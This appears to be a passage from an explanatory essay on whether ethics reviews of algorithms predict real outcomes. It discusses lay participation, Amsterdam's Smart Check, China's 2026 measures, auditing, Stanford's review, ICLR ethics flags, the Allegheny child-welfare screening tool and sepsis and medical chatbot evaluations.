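Researchers have asked much larger groups of lay people to imagine the effects of AI. In *Crowdsourcing Impacts*, Barnett and Diakopoulos (2022) asked online workers to assess algorithms that American government bodies were already using. Each worker read a short description, rated how far they agreed that the algorithm could harm society, and explained the rating. After discarding ratings with poor explanations, the researchers had 2,560 ratings of 745 algorithms. They used software to group the explanations by subject and merged the groups into 21 topics.

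On average, one worker raised about three topics per algorithm, two workers together raised five, and five workers together raised 8.7. Some were consequences that a designer could easily overlook. For example, workers pointed out that an algorithm for choosing which factories to inspect could lead to unnecessary closures, which could leave employees without jobs or health insurance and harm their mental health.

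The count exaggerates how much the crowd foresaw. About two of the 8.7 topics record only whether people thought the algorithm was good, bad or neutral, and a topic such as "environment" may be the algorithm's subject rather than a harm. Barnett and Diakopoulos acknowledge that they may have measured the volume of ideas rather than their quality. The crowd also didn't clearly raise some concerns that ethics researchers had listed, such as algorithms whose reasoning nobody can follow, or large changes to society. The first omission isn't surprising, because the workers had seen only a brief description.

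In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 960 Americans about an invented chatbot called Waso. Each participant read one of 24 scenarios, such as asking Waso for a recipe for a friend with a nut allergy. Some participants read only how Waso was used and had to say what might go wrong. Others also read about a failure, such as a recipe containing nuts, and had to describe a possible consequence.

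The researchers started with a list of failures and harms based on publicly reported incidents, but had to extend it to fit participants' answers. Participants mentioned people getting into trouble at school or work for using AI without permission, which the original list lacked. They also mentioned lost productivity, legal trouble and relying on AI too much. An employee's reprimand for using a chatbot rarely makes the news, so a list based on reported incidents could easily miss it.

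When participants had to say what might go wrong, about 27% of their answers mentioned made-up information and 28% mentioned poor output, but few mentioned malicious use or how developers collect their data. Most scenarios asked participants to imagine themselves as the user, which may have discouraged them from thinking about criminals. Most participants (93%) also used generative AI themselves. The few non-users raised data collection more often, and one complained that the technology depends on stolen work. A committee that gives its only lay seat to someone who likes using the technology may therefore never hear from people such as illustrators whose pictures the developer used for training.

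These studies give the argument from knowledge some support, since lay people do add items to a list. But neither study set experts the same task or checked whether the predicted harms occurred. Some research of this kind doesn't try to predict. *Anticipating Impacts* (2023) describes scenario writing, in which people write stories about possible futures, as a search for what is plausible. This helps a committee list possible harms, but not estimate how likely they are. The participants also weren't necessarily affected by the systems. Someone who rates a Medicare algorithm for a small fee, for example, may never have been a Medicare patient.

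### Token seats, technical papers and vetoes

Inviting the people affected and then ignoring them is an easy way to weaken them. A single patient on a committee of seven can lose every vote, and the hospital can still announce that it consulted patients. Amsterdam says that citizen participation played a crucial role in developing Smart Check, though the citizens advised the city to abandon it. The consultation had some effect, since the team removed variables that the citizens' council disliked. But the council couldn't decide whether the project went ahead, which was what it cared about most. The city discontinued the council in 2024.

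It is also hard to say who represents the people affected. About 35,000 people in Amsterdam were on welfare at the end of 2024, and the council had at most 15 members, some of whom spoke for organisations. *Rekenkamer kritisch* (Wagemakers and Hielkema, 2022) reports that the city's audit office had criticised the city for asking organisations instead of residents to take part in its plans remarkably often. Recipients may also have had different views of the program, and one whom a caseworker had wrongly investigated might have been keen to try it.

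The best way to fill the seat depends on its purpose. If a committee wants knowledge, it should look for someone like van der Vliet, who has decades of experience and has heard hundreds of other people's stories. If it wants to respect people's right to a say, it should let recipients elect a member or choose a recipient by lot, even if that person knows much less. A committee with two such seats could fill one each way.

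Another objection is that people already have a say in public bodies through elections, and that unelected activists shouldn't override an alderman. This objection has some merit, and in Amsterdam elected politicians did make the final decision. But voters can't influence a project that their representatives have never heard of. With companies, the people affected by a product can't vote the company out and may not even be its customers.

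Technical papers are a burden, but Smart Check suggests that members can manage them if someone explains the material. The council went through the list of variables and found one that it considered discriminatory. It couldn't have checked the bias tests, and it had stopped taking part before the team ran the first model in May 2022. So no recipients advised on which kind of fairness to pursue once the results were in, or on a correction that made things worse for parents. Members need plain summaries and a statistician who works for them rather than for the developer. They also need to be paid for their time, since the officials they meet with are salaried.

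The most serious worry is that members will block a system that would have helped other people. In the invented hospital, a patient who had suffered from unnecessary antibiotics might vote against the infection alarm because of its 95 false alarms. The patients it would have saved can't argue for it, because nobody knows yet who they are. Refusing a program also leaves the existing practice in place. Amsterdam went back to caseworkers who, by its own analysis, were biased against women and Dutch people, and it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, found this hard to accept.

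Front-line workers can have a conflict of interest too. Smart Check would eventually have replaced the caseworkers' first screening, so a caseworker on the committee could have had sound doubts about the program, a wish to keep that work, or both.

These are reasons to give affected people ordinary votes instead of a veto. They should also be able to publish their own opinion and, before launch, get a written answer from whoever is politically responsible. In Amsterdam, the elected councillors would then have received the Participation Council's letter a year before they actually first heard of Smart Check.

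## Does a review measure intentions, procedures or consequences?

Amsterdam's data protection officer approved Smart Check and its Participation Council opposed it, partly because they were judging different things. An ethics committee can judge what the developers are trying to do, how carefully they have gone about it, how the system behaves in tests, and what happens to people once it is in use. For the invented hospital's infection alarm, it might ask:

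| What the committee judges | Example question | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Does the hospital want to catch infections sooner, or to manage with fewer nurses? | The project plan, the staffing budget, and the targets managers have to meet |
| Care | Did the team check that doctors had recorded past infections correctly? | Notes from the check, and a sample of records that the committee can inspect |
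| Behaviour in tests | How many uninfected patients does the alarm flag? | A test on patients whose data the team did not use for training, preferably run by someone else |
| Outcomes | Do fewer patients die of infections than would have died without the alarm? | Results from wards with the alarm and from similar wards without it |

Before launch, the committee can have evidence about a model's purpose, the care taken in building it and its behaviour in tests, but it can only forecast outcomes. Smart Check looked good on the first three and still did badly in its pilot. A careless team may also launch a poorly tested program that happens to cause no harm.

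### China's six criteria

Article 15 of China's 2026 measures lists six criteria for a committee to focus on. In the translation by Geopolitechs, five of them include some version of the question whether the developers have taken measures:

| Criterion | What have the developers done? | What will the effects be? |
|---|---|---|
| Human well-being | | Does the project have scientific and social value? Do its aims contribute to well-being? Are its risks reasonable given its benefits? |
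| Fairness | Did they choose training data and design the system reasonably? Have they taken measures against bias, discrimination and exploitation? | |
| Controllability | Have they made plans for monitoring and emergencies? | Can the system cope with extreme conditions and interference? Can users control it and step in? |
| Transparency | Have they disclosed its purpose, logic and risks? Have they adopted effective ways of explaining it? | |
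| Accountability | Do they keep adequate logs? Are the staff qualified? | |
| Privacy | Have they taken sufficient measures to protect personal data? | |

Well-being is the only criterion under which a committee must explicitly weigh a project's risks against its benefits. Even there, one of the questions is about the project's aims, which almost any team can describe attractively. The alarm's aim is admirable whether it raises 95 or 500 false alarms per 1,000 patients. Weighing risks against benefits is harder, because the committee needs to know how likely each is.

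Under the fairness criterion, the committee has to ask whether the developers have taken measures to prevent discrimination, but not whether the system discriminates. Amsterdam's team could have given an excellent answer because it had corrected its model to treat nationalities more equally, but the correction made things worse for parents. A committee that also asked for error rates by group would be more likely to notice such a problem, and Article 15 doesn't prevent it from asking.

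A committee needs both tests and documents to assess controllability. Someone has to test the alarm with a missing laboratory result or a broken thermometer to see whether it still works. To judge whether users can step in, the committee would ideally watch some of them try, because a nurse may not know where the alarm's override button is. An emergency plan is easier to produce, but confirming that one exists doesn't show whether it would work.

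For transparency, the outcome of the review depends largely on how strictly the committee interprets the word "effective". The hospital's team could display the three measurements that contributed most to each warning. The committee could accept this as an explanation, or it could show ten nurses a warning and ask what they would do next. If the nurses ignore or misread the explanation, the technical means the team adopted isn't effective.

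Accountability is probably the easiest criterion to check directly. The committee can pick a past prediction at random and ask the team to reconstruct which data and version of the program produced it. Good logs help people find out who was responsible for a mistake, but a system with perfect logs can still make thousands of bad decisions.

Privacy measures have to be "sufficient", and a committee can also test this by asking an outsider to try to identify patients in the supposedly anonymous data. If a competent outsider fails, that is better evidence than a written description of the encryption, though a different outsider might succeed.

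A Chinese committee could therefore use the same six criteria either to demand extensive measurement or to approve a well-written file. The final version gives effects more prominence than the government's August 2025 draft did, published in English as CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026). The draft listed five items, most of them measures to adopt. It put social value and the balance of risks and benefits last, in the same item as staff qualifications, and had no separate item on privacy.

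In another respect, the final version seems narrower. The draft required applicants to assess the risks of a technology's "intended use, misuse, and abuse", whereas the final text, in Geopolitechs' translation, refers to its expected application. A committee can still ask about misuse, but applicants may no longer have to raise it.

Committees must normally re-examine approved projects at least every 12 months, or every six months if the project is on the government's list of work that needs a second opinion. They can suspend or end a project. But the rules direct them to look for changes in ethical risk, so they may miss a program that has harmed people at a steady rate since its launch. If the project hasn't changed much, two members can do the follow-up under the quicker procedure. That is risky because an unchanged program can perform much worse on new patients.

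### Auditing function, code and impact

*Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Mökander, Morley, Floridi and colleagues, 2021) defines ethics-based auditing as a structured process for checking whether the present or past behaviour of a person, part of an organisation or a technical system is consistent with relevant principles or norms. Auditors must be independent of the managers whose work they examine, but those managers remain responsible for the system and decide what to do about the findings.

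Audits can be divided into three kinds. In a functionality audit, the auditor examines the reasoning behind a system's decisions. In a code audit, the auditor reads the source code. In an impact audit, the auditor investigates what effects the system's outputs have, how severe they are and how often they occur.

In the hospital, a functionality audit could show that the alarm relies on antibiotic orders, and so partly repeats what doctors already suspect. A code audit could show that a programmer had typed the wrong threshold. Only an impact audit would show that nurses had stopped answering the pager, and that audit requires the alarm to be in use, at least in a trial.

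Mökander and colleagues recommend combining all three. They cite earlier work that traced most serious errors and accidents to flawed requirements rather than mistakes in the code. Suppose the hospital had asked for a program that predicts which patients doctors will treat for an infection. The programmers could write code that meets this requirement perfectly and passes its audit, but the alarm would miss the patients whose infections doctors tend to overlook.

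They acknowledge that their method is limited because an organisation can choose the principles the auditor applies, as long as these are coherent and justifiable. An auditor could have confirmed that Smart Check equalised the kind of error Amsterdam had chosen, but not that Amsterdam had chosen the right kind. At best, an audit makes the choice visible, so the city has to defend it in public.

One practical limit is that results from a controlled setting only partly show how a system will behave later, so Mökander and colleagues want auditors to keep examining systems in use. Even then, indirect effects that build up over years are hard to quantify. Companies may also cheat, as Volkswagen did with software that manipulated its cars' exhaust emissions during tests.

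Auditors also need information that the organisation may not have. If nobody knows which patients belong to an ethnic minority, the auditor can't tell whether the alarm works less well for them. A committee may have caused this problem by praising the team, on privacy grounds, for not recording ethnicity.

Mökander and colleagues conclude that auditing is neither good in itself nor enough to guarantee good outcomes. They list six potential advantages, including public trust and early warning of harm. Their paper is a good guide to what an auditor should examine, but it is weak evidence that auditing works because it offers no measurements showing that audited systems do less harm than others.

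### What Stanford measured

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review asked researchers whether it had made a difference. Its panel included professors from anthropology, communication, computer science, history, management science and engineering, medicine, philosophy, political science, and sociology. Of the first 41 proposals it reviewed, 35 were for small projects. In 26 of these, panellists raised ethical issues that the researchers hadn't mentioned.

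Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed the researchers on the small projects, and people from 23 of the 35 replied. All the respondents were willing to go through the review again, and 58% said it had influenced the design of their project, which is consistent with 15 of 26 people. With so few responses, the 95% confidence interval runs from 37% to 77%, according to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*, so the review may have influenced a minority of projects or most of them.

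In interviews, four of 16 researchers could name something concrete they had changed. One team working on sensors in buildings was thinking of reorganising its project around privacy, and another researcher changed how the team engaged with local experts. Six expected the review to affect their work later, and five thought it had changed nothing in their design. The remaining researcher said the panel's concerns were about how to collect data, but the team had already finished collecting it.

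These are changes to plans. They are worth having, because a review that changes no plans is unlikely to change any outcomes, but a changed plan can fail or backfire. For example, panellists worried that an AI tutor trained to keep students engaged would concentrate on those who were easiest to keep and neglect those most likely to drop out, who are often poorer. The team replied that this was one of the questions it was studying, and promised to consult experts on educational equity throughout. To find out whether the promise helped, someone would have to compare drop-out rates among poorer students in classes with and without the tutor.

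Even the figures on plans may overstate the review's effect. Bernstein and colleagues didn't know how much attention the researchers had paid to ethics beforehand, and a few had applied for the grant partly because of the review. In the survey, 73% agreed that the review had made public criticism of their project less likely. That matters to a university, but less criticism doesn't necessarily mean less harm, since harm can go unnoticed.

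By November 2024, the review had covered more than 160 proposals from over 250 researchers, with more than $67 million in funding. Stanford HAI (2024) told the National Science Foundation that bias came up as a risk in 80% of the projects, deliberate misuse in 61%, and worsening inequality in 60%. These figures count the risks that researchers and panellists raised. They don't show how many projects turned out to be biased, or how many became less biased because of the review. They may also partly reflect the application form, which prompts researchers to think about common concerns.

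The letter describes researchers who wanted to predict which new chemicals would be toxic and realised that someone could use their program to design poisons. The panel pressed them to go beyond publishing instructions on proper use and monitoring who used the program. They consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate, and went back to the panel for help. The panel then developed guidelines on the misuse of AI in biomedicine. The researchers clearly took the problem seriously, but the case doesn't show whether the guidelines have stopped anyone from making a poison.

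Stanford HAI seems aware of the gap. It suggests the foundation should ask whether a project has a way to evaluate potential harms, and should judge the project's success partly by whether it has contributed to any harm. The letter includes no such results for Stanford's own projects.

### Do reviews only measure intentions?

An ethics committee can check records and test results as well as motives, so it is too strong to say, as some critics would, that these reviews measure only good intentions. But many committees don't check the records or results, and the criticism is fair when an approval is based only on what developers promise to do.

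The main reason for suspicion is that developers write their documents to pass review. *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (2025) cites evidence that AI researchers often skip ethics statements or write very little, and that they may describe their work optimistically because reviewers will judge it. Zhao Jingwu (2025), a law scholar at Beihang University in Beijing, complains that China's reviews of science and technology can be mere formalities. An engineer at Stanford described the last round of questions as "busy work", because the panel wanted an answer that wasn't going to change the research.

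The best evidence on whether researchers keep such promises comes from ICLR, a leading AI conference at which reviewers can flag a paper for ethical concerns. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, found 1,857 flagged papers that the conference had rejected or the authors had withdrawn. They traced 446 of these to a later public version and checked whether the authors had dealt with the concern:

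| What changed | Papers |
|---|---|
| Nothing related to the concern | 217 |
| Mainly the wording, such as the discussion of harms | 153 |
| Procedures, such as consent or access to data | 14 |
| Methods, such as the data or the tests | 5 |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 |

In 83% of cases, the authors left the research itself unchanged. Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. While reviewers could still raise their scores, authors often made concessions that they dropped after the rejection. A committee that had recorded those concessions as commitments would have been misled.

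Some flags may have been mistaken, and usually only one of a paper's three to five reviewers raised the concern, so the study doesn't show that 83% of the authors behaved badly. Authors who abandoned a project because of a flag wouldn't appear among the 446, so the figures may understate the effect of the reviews. The reviewers also lost all influence once they rejected a paper, whereas a hospital's committee can come back and check.

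They were also reviewing finished research. Nishi and colleagues recommend reviewing earlier, while authors can still change their data and experiments, and the Stanford researcher who had already collected data would presumably agree. But there is less to measure in an early review. If a committee reviews the alarm before anyone has built it, the design is easy to change but there are no test results. A week before launch, the committee has those results, but the team has already spent its budget.

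Reviewing a project in stages is a partial answer. *Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)* describes a proposal to divide the ethics review of medical AI into three stages: access to data, silent evaluation, and evaluation in patient care. The committee could judge purpose and care at the first stage, the alarm's behaviour at the second, and some outcomes at the third, before the hospital adopted the alarm everywhere.

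The critics also complain that nobody measures the harm. Andrews asks how a government can avoid harm it doesn't measure, citing Robodebt, an Australian scheme that automatically demanded money back from people who had received benefits. The government eventually agreed to refund or cancel 470,000 wrongly issued debts as part of a settlement worth about 1.2 billion Australian dollars. An early count of the wrong debts could have exposed the problem much sooner.

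But Robodebt also shows what a committee can work out without measuring outcomes. The scheme spread a person's annual income evenly over the year. Suppose someone earned $26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost their job and correctly claimed benefits. Averaging would assign them $1,000 for each of the year's 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which they earned nothing, so they would appear to have claimed benefits while working. A committee that tried this one example could have refused the scheme before any letters were sent.

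### Care, luck and rights

Defenders of ethics review can point out that the law also judges people by their foresight and care. In an American case about a runaway barge in 1947, Judge Learned Hand proposed that someone is negligent if they fail to take a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size:

B < P × L

Suppose the hospital could pay someone $2,000 to double-check the alarm's threshold, and without the check there is a 1% chance of a mistake that does $1 million of harm. The expected harm is $10,000, so the hospital should pay for the check. Skipping it would be careless even if the threshold turned out to be correct.

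Judging how carefully people acted makes sense because outcomes depend partly on luck. Suppose false alarms lead the hospital to give 20 patients antibiotics they don't need, and each patient has a 5% chance of a serious side effect. There is a 36% chance that nobody has one and an 8% chance that three or more people do. One hospital could therefore look safe and another reckless even if both used the same alarm equally carefully.

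Bad luck becomes a weaker defence as a system spreads. If 100 hospitals use the alarm in the same way, about 100 patients will suffer a serious side effect, almost certainly between 70 and 130, so luck has little effect on the total. A company whose product reaches millions of people can reasonably blame bad luck for a rare disaster, but not for a high rate of common injuries.

The comparison with the law also supports the critics in one way. A negligence case normally begins because somebody has been hurt, so the court already knows about the injury when it examines the defendant's care. An ethics committee that approves a system and never hears about the resulting injuries lacks the information that would lead a court to look more closely.

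Defenders have a stronger case on rights. Andrews describes a mother in Connecticut who wanted her disabled son to move into her rented home. Her landlord refused because of an automated screening result that gave no reasons. The result was based on a dropped shoplifting charge from before the accident that left the son unable to walk or talk. He spent a year longer in a nursing home than he needed to.

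The mother would have had a fair complaint even if the program was right about most tenants, because she couldn't challenge a decision that nobody had explained to her. A committee could have seen this problem before launch by asking what rejected applicants would be told. Recording teenagers' voices without permission would also be wrong, even if the recordings led to an excellent test for depression, so a committee can refuse such projects without predicting their results.

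Consent forms and a right of appeal may remove the objections to a program based on rights, but they aren't enough reason to approve it, because they don't show that it helps anyone. Whether a program respects some rights also depends on its effects. For example, a committee can't tell whether a program treats disabled patients worse unless somebody measures how it treats them.

A stated purpose can also give people something to enforce. Under European data protection law, an organisation that collects personal data for one purpose generally can't reuse it for an incompatible one. If the hospital collected patients' records to detect infections, a committee could cite that purpose in objecting if a manager later proposed using the records to decide which nurses to dismiss.

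A stated purpose does much less to restrain people who never agreed to it. One Stanford team wanted to build models that analyse satellite images and similar data, and promised to use them only for work on sustainability. The panel objected that naming the danger of malicious use did nothing to prevent it. A government that obtained the models could still use them for surveillance, despite the researchers' promise.

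## Do judgments made before launch match what happens afterwards?

An ethics audit can rarely be checked against results, because reviewers seldom publish their reasoning and organisations seldom measure what happened next. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did both for the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a program that scores reports of suspected child neglect.

### The approval in Allegheny County

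When someone reports a neglected child in Allegheny County, a call screener decides whether to send an investigator. Since August 2016, screeners have also had a score from 1 to 20, which ranks the risk that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years. A program calculates it from hundreds of items in the county's records, such as earlier reports, time in jail and mental health treatment, and the screener gets the highest score in the household. The county normally investigates if that score is 18 or more, but a supervisor can decide otherwise (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). State law requires the county to investigate reports of abuse whatever the score.

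Allegheny County asked Tim Dare, a philosopher at the University of Auckland, and Eileen Gambrill, a professor of child and family studies at Berkeley, whether using such a tool was ethical. In *Ethical Analysis*, Dare and Gambrill (2017) relied on two papers by the developers and didn't test the program. The report is dated April 2017, after the launch, but it discusses the tool as a proposal, and the county's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* places the review before the launch.

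Dare and Gambrill mainly argued that the county should compare the tool with screeners working without it. Screeners already make mistakes, so the tool's mistakes are an objection only if it makes more of them. Dare and Gambrill expected fewer, because they believed that predictive models were more accurate than checklists and even than very good professionals. They also thought it mattered that the county would score a family only after someone had reported it. A report gives officials some reason to look at a family's records, which they wouldn't have if they scored every child at birth.

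The two reviewers were more worried about race. Black children in the county were almost three times as likely as white children to have contact with the child welfare system, and a program trained on its records could repeat any bias in them. The reviewers pointed out that in policing, biased searches produce records that lead to more searches. They thought child welfare was different because a high score leads someone to visit the home, find out how the family is really doing and offer help.

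They concluded that failing to use the most accurate way of predicting risk would itself raise "significant ethical issues". Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Ethical Analysis* (2019) quotes this judgment with approval. But they also set conditions: the county had to train its staff, restrict access to the scores, monitor the tool, fund child protection properly, and ensure that a high score led to effective help rather than punishment.

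NCCPR's *Predictive analytics in Pittsburgh child welfare* (2018) questions whether the review was independent. NCCPR, which campaigns against what it considers needless removals of children, describes one reviewer as a faculty colleague of one of the tool's creators (NCCPR, 2022). This reported connection is a fair reason to read the review sceptically, but it doesn't show that the reviewers were wrong.

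### Did screening improve?

The county hired two Stanford researchers to evaluate the tool. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, compared about 31,000 children reported for neglect before the launch with about 34,000 reported afterwards. They counted an investigation as accurate if the county then took further action or if someone reported the child again within two months. Accuracy rose by this measure, but part of the gain faded. It faded faster for black children, for whom accuracy did not improve significantly overall. Decisions not to investigate may have become slightly less accurate.

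After the reviewers approved the tool, the county cut back one of the safeguards they had approved with it. Dare and Gambrill had taken some comfort from a rule that someone must visit the home of every child under seven before the screener decides, because these visits seemed to correct for racial bias. When the county introduced the tool, it lowered the age limit to under four, though it added some other reasons for a visit. Most of the small loss of accuracy was among children aged four to six, and Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince suggest that the rule change may explain it.

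Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, had more years of data. Their results give these figures for every 1,000 reports of neglect:

| What happened to the report | Before the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| White children: no investigation, but a child entered foster care within six months | 15 | 12 |
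| Black children: no investigation, but a child entered foster care within six months | 30 | 27 |
| White children: an investigation that confirmed no allegation | 217 | 178 |
| Black children: an investigation that confirmed no allegation | 248 | 202 |

The drop in fruitless investigations is fairly good evidence for the tool. Investigators don't see the score, so it can't directly influence what they find. Over the same period, fruitless investigations became more common among reports of abuse, where the score plays no part in screening, so the improvement wasn't just a general trend.

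The drop in missed cases is less convincing. A case counts as missed only if a child later enters foster care, so the number falls whenever the county removes fewer children for any reason. Rittenhouse and colleagues couldn't check this directly, because the county investigates every report of abuse and so has no missed abuse cases to compare. But their figures imply that the share of abuse reports that led to foster care within six months fell by about a quarter for white children and a fifth for black children. Missed cases of neglect fell by 22% and 11% respectively, so a general fall in removals could explain the whole change. However, the drop came mainly from families with the highest scores, as one would expect if the tool was working.

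The reviewers seem to have been right that decisions would improve, but the improvement was modest. They had treated the greater accuracy of predictive models as settled. But the county's gain in accuracy depended on how screeners used the scores, and nobody had measured that yet.

### Did the racial gap grow?

Before the launch, the county was 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about a black child than one about a white child. Rittenhouse and colleagues estimate that the tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points and the gap in removals within three months by about 1.7 points, or nearly half.

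Two of the three researchers disclose that they built the tool, and their estimates have changed. An earlier draft, *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protective Services* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2022), found no significant effect on the investigation gap across all reports, but a large one for reports scored 19 or 20. The journal version uses a different comparison. This is a reason not to rely on the exact figure, though it doesn't make the result wrong.

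In the county's second commissioned evaluation, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023) reached a similar conclusion about a rebuilt version of the tool. They found that racial gaps generally narrowed but did not disappear. Removals within 180 days of an investigation for neglect fell by 2.7 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points after reports of abuse. They warn that they couldn't fully separate the tool's effect from other policy changes, or tell what would have happened without COVID-19.

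The county's own summary is more favorable. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023) reports "suggestive evidence" that the gap in removals had disappeared. A table in the county's 2024 research review gives the reduction as 100%, without the word "suggestive". A committee that read only the county's account would be too confident in the result.

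*The Devil is in the Details*, an audit by the civil liberties group ACLU and data analysts, applied a recent version of the county's rules to older records. It found that 33% of black households would count as high risk, compared with 20% of other households. One cause is that the rules use the highest score in the household. In the audit's example, someone reports concern about a five-year-old with a score of 5, but the family counts as high risk because a 15-year-old sibling scores 18.

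Cheng and colleagues calculated what would have happened if screeners had simply followed the tool. The racial gap in investigations would have been 20%, compared with 9% when screeners also used their own judgment, according to Pandey and Saxena's *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026). *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022) reports that the finding about race held when the researchers redid their calculations, but the finding about accuracy did not. In the first analysis, the tool alone was 4.5% more accurate than screeners using it, and in the second it was 2% less accurate.

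Rittenhouse and colleagues object, correctly, that nobody meant the tool to work alone. The two sets of results are still compatible. The tool's decisions alone would have been more unequal than those of screeners using it, and screeners' decisions were less unequal with the tool than without it. An engineer who tested only the model before launch could easily have predicted that the gap would grow, when in fact it shrank.

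Dare and Gambrill were right not to reject the tool over race. They argued that unequal records matter less if a high score leads to help, but that reason remains unproven. The racial gap seems to have narrowed partly because the county investigated more high-risk white families. That is good for those families' children if investigations help, and it spreads a burden more evenly if they don't. Rittenhouse and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know the harms and benefits of an investigation.

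### Did the county meet the conditions?

The evidence on the conditions is mixed:

| Condition | What happened |
|---|---|
| Train the staff | The county trained its screeners, but those whom researchers interviewed for a 2022 study didn't know which data the tool used or how it weighted them. |
| Restrict access to scores | Investigators and caseworkers never see them. |
| Monitor the tool | The county commissioned two evaluations of its effects and published both. |
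| Provide effective help | The two evaluations counted services, new reports and removals, but not whether the services worked. |

Some screeners reran the program with slightly different details to see what affected the score, and one asked a researcher to explain it. Dare and Gambrill had mainly asked for training on the limits of predictions and on confirmation bias, so the county may have done what they asked and still left its staff confused.

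The screeners didn't follow the tool blindly. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a fault that caused the tool to show some wrong scores after launch. Screeners' decisions matched the correct scores, which they couldn't see, more closely than the wrong ones they were shown. As the reviewers had hoped, professional judgment caught some of the tool's mistakes.

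According to HRDAG (2023), the data analysts who worked on the ACLU's audit, both the ACLU and the US Justice Department later became concerned that the tool also permanently flagged parents with disabilities. The published comparisons by race can't show whether it did. One reason given for calling the tool ethical was that it did not score every child at birth, but the county later added a second tool that NCCPR describes as an attempt to do so. The second tool had its own ethics reviews, so the county didn't break the terms of the first approval.

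Pandey and Saxena argue that the review covered only predictive accuracy and did not address whether poverty should count as a sign of danger. The first criticism is unfair, since much of the review is about consent, stigma, training and money, but the second is more accurate. Dare and Gambrill suggested that a racial gap might not be a concern if it reflected greater need among poorer families. A parent who has been poor might have asked whether a home visit from an investigator meets that need. Pandey and Saxena found no sign in the official documents they read that affected families had taken part.

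Similar tools have had different effects elsewhere. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports an experiment in a Colorado county that gave child protection workers access to a score for some cases and not others. Access reduced the number of children who went to hospital with injuries. This is more convincing than a change in removals because the agency doesn't decide who gets hurt. Racial gaps in investigations also narrowed among low-risk children, but only 4% of the children involved with the agency were black and the estimates are imprecise.

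In another western county, staff could see the score in morning meetings but not afternoon ones because of a technical limitation. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, used this difference to compare about 130,000 records. When staff could see the score, they investigated fewer low-risk families, but the effect was small, faded over time and didn't extend to higher-risk cases. In Allegheny, most of the change was among high-risk families, whom the county investigates by default.

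California never launched its version. NCCPR reports that the state abandoned a related tool, which had received an ethics review in 2018, after concluding that it missed real dangers and risked making racial bias worse.

### The sepsis alarm

Technical reviewers have made bad forecasts too. Epic, which makes medical records software, sold a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. In Epic's own tests, the model had an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

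Wong and colleagues (2021) tested the first version of the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Its AUC was 0.63, its sensitivity 33% and its precision 12%. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* still cites these figures as a cause for concern. Of every 1,000 stays, about 66 involved sepsis. The model caught about 22 of these, missed 44, and raised roughly 160 false alarms.

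*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* tested the same version in two county emergency departments and found that a random alarm would have had similar specificity. According to the paper, doctors' orders for antibiotics and blood cultures may also have influenced the score, a flaw that the invented infection alarm shared.

Epic has since released a second version of its sepsis model, so the Michigan figures no longer describe the current product. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covered 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. That is a large improvement, but the model still had low precision and produced many alerts, and results varied considerably between hospitals.

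The new version's measured performance also depends on whether one evaluates whole stays or individual predictions, because the model keeps updating its score during a stay. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found an AUC of 0.86 and a precision of 14.5% for whole stays. For individual predictions, the AUC was 0.62 and precision was about 4%, or roughly 24 false alerts for every true one. A hospital executive choosing a product would probably see the whole-stay figures, while a nurse answering the alerts would experience something closer to the individual-prediction figures.

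Hospitals could have avoided much of the first version's failure by testing the model on their own patients without showing staff its alerts, as Michigan's researchers effectively did. Any hospital could have learned within months that the model missed two-thirds of cases. A philosopher could have asked for this test, but running it required technical skill. Even a good result wouldn't have shown whether using the model helped patients live longer.

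### The chatbot and the patient

In a *Nature Medicine* study, Bean and colleagues (2026) tested how well people do with the help of a good model. They gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some participants used one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home.

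When the researchers gave the models the descriptions directly, the models' answers included a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and were right about the kind of care needed 56.3% of the time. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right care in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the people without a chatbot.

Part of the trouble was that people left out important symptoms when talking to a chatbot, and didn't always pick out the right condition when it mentioned several. Standard medical exam questions didn't predict these problems, and neither did tests in which another model played the patient. An expert panel that saw the 94.9% result before launch would have had good technical evidence but still misjudged the product.

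All three models were old by the end of 2026, so these percentages shouldn't be applied to current chatbots. A newer model may produce better questions that draw out the missing symptoms. But a higher exam score wouldn't show that it does, because the three older models already got most of the answers right.

### Do research ethics committees get it right?

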